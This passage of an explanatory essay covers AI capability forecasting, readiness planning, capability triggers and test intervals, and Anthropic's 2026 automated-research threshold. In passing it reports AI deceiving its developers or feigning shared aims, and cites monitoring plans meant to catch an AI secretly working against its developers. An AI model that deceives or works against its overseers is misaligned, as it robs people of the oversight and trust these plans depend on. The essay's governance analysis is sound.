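The third question keeps forecasters from blending two possible futures into one they do not expect. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, and a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the doubling time will stay the same, 15% that it will immediately halve and 15% that it will immediately double. Over a year, the three cases give 10-fold, 100-fold and 3-fold growth. The median is 10-fold whether or not the forecaster allows for a change, so the median alone would not show the 15% chance of 100-fold growth.

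Past changes in rate offer a rough starting point for that probability. According to a recent comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change then and roughly doubled in late 2025. If we count about four years of data for each company, that is two changes in eight company-years, or about one chance in four per company per year.

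Two events make a very weak base rate, and people noticed them because they were large. nostalgebraist also suggests that both could have come from training models to reason at length, which benefited Anthropic later than OpenAI. On that view, Anthropic sped up only once, and another acceleration would require another new method. If METR is right that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, further acceleration is more likely. Forecasters should say which explanation their forecast relies on.

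The fourth and fifth steps reveal contradictions in a forecaster's answers. A record level cannot fall, so the chance that it exceeds 167 hours by some date must equal the chance that it reaches 167 hours before that date. Suppose a forecaster accepts November's 27 hours as the current level, gives a median doubling time of 4 months and expects 167 hours, about a working month, in 2029. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about ten and a half months at that rate, so the first two answers imply a date in the autumn of 2027. The forecaster may well expect a slowdown, but should then have given it a high probability in the third step.

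For the last step, the score can be the share of the extrapolation's error that the forecaster removed. If 2026 had ended at November's figure of 27 hours, the old trend's extrapolation of about 20 hours would have been 0.43 doublings too low and Cotra's median of 24 hours 0.17 too low, so Cotra would have removed about 60% of the error. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so the first step should also include a rule for what happens if the test changes. Costa recommends that every dated forecast name the version of its benchmark and explain how to link that version to later ones.

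Researchers have tested some of these steps better than others. Schonger and Sele's experiment supports giving doubling times and asking for dates, though the participants were students answering questions about an epidemic. Tournaments have often compared forecasters with simple extrapolation, which is a useful baseline because it is hard to beat.

The evidence that confirming the current level helps forecasters is indirect. AI Digest respondents who answered after the o3 announcement made more accurate FrontierMath forecasts, but they were not randomly assigned to that group, and seeing such a large jump could also have changed their view of the rate of progress.

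The argument for a separate question about changes in rate comes from cases like Todd's, where a forecaster chose a value between two trends, not from an experiment. Asking the question could make forecasts worse, because people may exaggerate the chance of a change once a questionnaire draws attention to it. Organisers could test this by asking a random half of a panel the extra question and comparing the two halves' interval scores a year later.

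## What should safety plans do when the rate is uncertain?

A safety plan that depends on a date can fail just because the forecast rate is wrong. Suppose engineers need 24 months to build a safeguard, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing an AI model, and the ability that makes it necessary is five doublings away. METR's January data gave doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, measured from 2019, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Five doublings would take about 32, 22 or 15 months at those rates, so the safeguard would be ready in time only at the slowest one.

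| Doubling time | Danger arrives after | Safeguard is | AI's ability when the safeguard is ready, relative to the danger level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 32 months | 8 months early | 0.4 times |
| 131 days | 22 months | 2.5 months late | 1.5 times |
| 89 days | 15 months | 9 months late | 9 times |

The plan succeeds only at the slowest rate. Its margin is zero at a doubling time of 146 days, which lies between two estimates from the same data. Even at the slowest rate, the margin disappears if the engineering work overruns by a third.

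The last column also shows that when a safeguard is nine months late, AI has already gone three doublings past the level the engineers designed for, so the safeguard may no longer work.

Planners can start earlier, build something simpler, or slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or pace development, ideally across the whole industry. A company that pauses alone gains less time. If its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, a nine-month pause delays the danger by only three months.

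### How early to be ready

Having a safeguard ready too early also has drawbacks, so planners have to choose how much risk of lateness to accept. Let F(t) be the probability that the danger has arrived by month t, and let r be the month the safeguard is ready. Let L be the loss from each month the safeguard is late, and E the loss from each month it is ready before the danger arrives. E includes running costs, slower products and other work that people could have done instead.

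Consider postponing r by one month. With probability F(r) the danger is already here, and the delay costs L. Otherwise the delay saves E. At the best date the two balance:

L × F(r) = E × (1 − F(r)), and therefore F(r) = E / (E + L).

The planner should aim for the E/(E + L) quantile of the arrival dates, where E is how bad it is to be a month early and L is how bad it is to be a month late. If being late is nine times as bad, the target is the 10th percentile. Shops use the same calculation to decide how many newspapers to stock, given the cost of running out and the cost of unsold copies.

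Suppose a planner's median arrival date is 22 months away, with a 10% chance that the danger comes before month 15 and a 10% chance that it comes after month 32. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, the targets are:

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Quantile | Be ready by month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 22 |
| 3 | 25% | 18 |
| 9 | 10% | 15 |
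| 99 | 1% | 11 |

Raising the cost ratio from 9 to 99 moves the target by only four months, so planners do not need to know the costs precisely. The spread of arrival dates deserves more attention, because forecasters often make it too narrow. In the AI Digest survey, 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome only 58% of the time. If the planner's 80% range also has a 58% chance of containing the arrival date, and early and late misses are equally likely, the chance that the danger comes before month 15 is about 21%, and the true 10th percentile is month 12.

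A safeguard that takes 24 months will miss all four targets, but the calculation still shows the most it is worth spending to finish sooner. There is about a 61% chance that the danger will have arrived by month 24, so with L = 9E, finishing a month sooner saves about 5E on average.

### When the harm is irreversible

The rule assumes that the damage from lateness grows steadily. That assumption fits fraud, for example, because each month without protection adds more victims, but it fits extinction poorly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so such risks call for prevention.

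Take the extreme case in which any lateness at all causes a single loss D. Postponing readiness by a month then costs D times the chance that the danger arrives in that month, and saves E if it has not arrived. If f(r) is the probability density of arrival in month r, the best date satisfies

f(r) / (1 − F(r)) = E / D.

The left side is the chance that the danger arrives in a given month, given that it has not arrived yet. If the catastrophe is as bad as 100 months of being ready too early, the safeguard should be ready when this chance reaches 1%, around month 11 in the example. If it is as bad as 1,000 months, the safeguard should be ready around month 8 or 9.

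Most real cases probably fall between the two. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not immediately cause a disaster. If each month without the safeguard carries a small chance h of a disaster with loss D, then L is roughly hD and the quantile rule applies again.

As D grows without limit, both rules require immediate readiness at any cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this objection to arguments from asymmetric costs, since anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The rules can only compare estimated costs, and the estimates for extinction vary enormously.

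They also assume that the plan does not affect the arrival date, but it may. The RAND review notes that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling because chipmakers planned their work to keep up with it. A government that announces an urgent programme because AI might arrive soon could make it arrive sooner.

### Triggers instead of dates

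A *capability trigger* replaces the date with a measured level of AI ability at which the plan requires a set action. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment or development if those protections are missing.

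The essay's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger might be that the model gives someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a better than 10% chance of success, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) discusses candidate triggers for other risks.

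People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment, because those who think the capability is imminent expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing.

But a plan with a trigger still depends on the rate, because protections take time to build. Karnofsky himself describes a company that expects models with the dangerous capability "in N years" and staffs its safety teams accordingly. If the company waits for the trigger before starting, the trigger has to be far enough below the danger level to leave time to build the protections.

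### Test intervals and safety margins

The trigger must also allow for growth between tests. A model could fall just short of the trigger on one test and pass it the next day, and nobody would know until the next test. If tests are six months apart, ability grows 1.9-fold between them at a doubling time of 196 days, 2.6-fold at 131 days and 4.1-fold at 89 days.

If I is the time between tests, B is the time from the trigger to a working safeguard and D is the doubling time, the trigger has to be below the danger level by a factor of

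2^((I + B) / D).

The table gives this factor for two cases, both with tests every six months. In the first, the developer starts the whole 24-month project when the trigger fires. In the second, it has done most of the work beforehand and needs only three more months.

| Doubling time | Growth between tests | Factor, 24 months of work left | Factor, 3 months of work left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
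| 196 days | 1.9 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 125 | 4.3 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 1,200 | 8.4 |

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at a time horizon of 170 hours, about a working month. At the fastest rate, a developer that had not started preparing would need a trigger at about 8 minutes, which the best models had passed by early 2025. A developer with only three months of work left could set it at 20 hours. A trigger is therefore most useful for the last, quick steps, such as switching on restrictions or moving a model to a more secure data centre, while slower work has to start on the basis of a forecast.

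The margin must also cover measurement error. METR's upper estimate for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and a safety plan could allow for this error by acting on the upper one. Karnofsky adds that a model can seem to lack an ability until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. He suggests a "buffer" that makes the protections mandatory when tests show that the capability is near.

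AI companies have set their test intervals by the calendar and by growth in effective compute (hardware and algorithms combined). OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning.

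Crox uses Epoch AI's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute doubles in about 3.5 months, quadruples in about 7 and grows sixfold in about 9. Intervals based on effective compute shorten automatically if progress speeds up, unlike calendar intervals. But to use them, developers have to estimate algorithmic progress, which is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

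Later frameworks rely less on fixed multiples. In 2025 OpenAI tied its tests to new frontier models and major changes in how it deploys them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This is the right way to define a margin, but it works only if the company estimates the rate of progress correctly.

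Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also assesses individual models when it releases them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no numerical margin for its threshold on automated research but suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

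### When tests saturate or results lag

A trigger fails if its test can no longer distinguish a model just below the danger level from one far above it. This has begun to happen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

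One option is to require evidence that a model is below the trigger, rather than evidence that it has reached it. Tests are usually easier than the dangerous task, so a low score can show that a model is safely below the trigger. A model that passes them all may still be harmless, but the tests no longer provide evidence that it is. A cautious developer would then act as though the model had reached the trigger until a harder test was available. This covers the period when the tests can't show that a model is safe, though it causes some false alarms, and it gives the developer a reason to build harder tests in time. The RAND review recommends benchmarks with new questions every month and secret test sets, run by organisations outside the leading AI companies.

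Results can also arrive too late. Faster research produces better models only after months of work, and they must then be tested before the change appears in the trend. This delay adds to I in the margin formula. A four-month delay multiplies the required margin by about 1.9 if the doubling time is 131 days and by about 2.6 if it is 89 days.

Developers can reduce the delay by watching *leading indicators*, which change before the models do, such as the share of a company's research that AI already does. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes both a leading and a lagging indicator for its highest level of AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging one is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

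Leading indicators are harder to measure well. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

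Another objection is that a trigger may fire without anyone acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. AI has since done such things, or come close, without causing a pause. The RAND review observes that AI passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy much. It advises against automatic "trip wires" and prefers triggers for reassessment, such as AI becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.

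The 2020 example is somewhat unfair because hindsight makes it easy to choose triggers that fired. A model that misleads a tester in an experiment may also pose little danger. Still, a trigger that people reinterpret after it fires has the same weakness as a forecast without a date. Developers would find it harder to evade a reassessment if they had to publish their decision and reasons by a fixed deadline.

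Anthropic's commitments have become weaker. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had hoped governments would be helping to coordinate the strongest safeguards by the time AI reached the higher thresholds.

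Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would have to follow. For now, a company that misses its commitments mainly risks its reputation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that missing the goals in its safety roadmap would "reflect poorly" on the company.

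### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of a test. Its policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company reaches it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

A doubling here means two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

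*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statements changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that such a delay had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, and said that observations of its current models were not the reason.

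A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The determination followed a disagreement about the August risk report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better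 than "less than two".

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's criticism is fair, because no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of the acceleration had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Reporting only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on hid how close it was. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic's determination came almost four months late. In that time, ability would grow about 1.9-fold at a doubling time of 131 days, or 2.5-fold at 89 days.

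Acting on expectations avoids this delay, but it makes the plan depend on forecasts again, and outsiders can't check them. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic also redacted material from METR's assessment that included forecasts for future models.

The policy's definition gives no probability at which a doubling counts as expected, but the readiness rule suggests one. If p is the chance that AI crosses the threshold before the developer could otherwise respond, acting now is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)E, or equivalently when p > E/(E + L). If being late is nine times as bad as being early (L = 9E), a developer should act at a 10% chance. A developer that waits until the crossing seems more likely than not is treating the two errors as equally bad.

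Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stop. It plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development, which it will search for signs of misconduct by people or AI. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Much of this work is slow, so it needs to start when the company expects a capability, before tests can confirm it.

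### Dividing work between early and late arrival

Safety researchers have to decide how much of today's work should assume that dangerous AI will arrive soon. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that society may invest too little in preparing for early arrival, even if it is fairly unlikely. Nobody will get another chance to prepare for that case, whereas many more people will have time to work on the problem if AI arrives late.

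A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose early arrival has probability p, and researchers spend a share x of today's work on it and the rest on late arrival. If AI does come late, future researchers will add K times today's total. Returns diminish, so let the benefit in each case be the logarithm of the work done. The researchers then maximise

p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x + K),

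which gives x = p(1 + K), up to a maximum of 1. With a 20% chance of early arrival and no future work, 20% of today's effort should go to the early case. If future researchers will add twice today's total, the share rises to 60%, and if they will add four times as much, it rises to 100%.

The result depends heavily on how much work can achieve in a short time. If the same effort brings only half the benefit in the early case, the 60% drops to 33%. The model also treats future work as a perfect substitute for present work, which it often isn't.

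The philosopher Toby Ord examined when work on existential risk is most useful in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Work done long before a danger arrives is hard to target, because researchers don't yet know what the problem will look like. But some work is more useful when done early, such as setting the direction of a field before changing course becomes difficult, or bringing in people who will contribute for years. Researchers who expect the danger to arrive late should therefore put more of today's effort into training and recruiting, and leave detailed technical solutions until they know more about the systems involved.

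Very short timelines call for different priorities. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what developers would need at a minimum if AI could replace top AI researchers within about three years. His two aims were to prevent anyone from stealing the model or the key research secrets behind it, and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not secretly working against its developers. He avoided relying on major scientific breakthroughs and favoured methods that already partly worked, such as monitoring what models do and keeping their written reasoning readable.

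Better security and monitoring help whether AI arrives in two years or fifteen, while a six-year doctoral programme helps only if it arrives late. The RAND review recommends giving priority to investments that are useful on any timeline, such as government expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, but notes that many of them would not mature in time under the shortest timelines. An organisation that funds only projects considered useful on any timeline could therefore still neglect early arrival.

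### The costs of planning for the fastest rate

The argument for early preparation depends on E, which is easy to underestimate because some of the costs are hard to see. The RAND review notes that rules that come too soon can burden small companies more than large ones, discourage openly available models, and hinder people who use AI for defence. Some research never happens as a result, and nobody can count the discoveries it might have produced.

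Early rules can also be wrong. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and protections of 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two. Rules are harder to change once they become law, and a company can spend its safety budget complying with them instead of dealing with newer risks.

Preparing early can also damage a planner's credibility. A planner who correctly prepares for the 10th percentile arrival date will be early nine times out of ten. If the planner does this for three unrelated dangers, there is a 73% chance that none arrives by its target date. The public may conclude that the planner keeps raising false alarms, even if every decision was right. Planners can limit the damage by announcing the probability with the date and saying in advance that they expect to be early.

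In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against drastic early measures. They expect AI to take decades to spread through society because organisations adopt it slowly, and they recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think concentrate power and create single points of failure. Defences outside the model can work even when its own safeguards fail. For example, Karnofsky notes in his essay that tight controls on key materials and DNA synthesis might prevent biological attacks even if AI gave expert advice.

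Resilience has a clear advantage when the rate of AI progress is uncertain, because much of it is useful whether progress is fast or slow. Better hospitals and more secure software also help against ordinary epidemics and hackers. But resilience takes time to build, so like any other safeguard, it may not be ready in time if progress is fast. The capacity to recover also doesn't help against a harm so severe that nobody could recover from it. Slow adoption gives only partial protection, since an AI company can use a dangerous model in its own research before anyone else adopts it.

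The readiness rule applies to each safeguard separately, so planners don't have to choose one speed for all of them. A team that evaluates new models costs little and does useful work even before it is needed, so setting it up a month late might do 99 times as much harm as setting it up a month early. In the earlier example, the team should be in place by month 11. For a licensing law that would keep small firms out of the market, the ratio might be only 3, which moves the target to month 18. Legislators can reduce the harm of acting early by passing such a law in advance and having it take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability.
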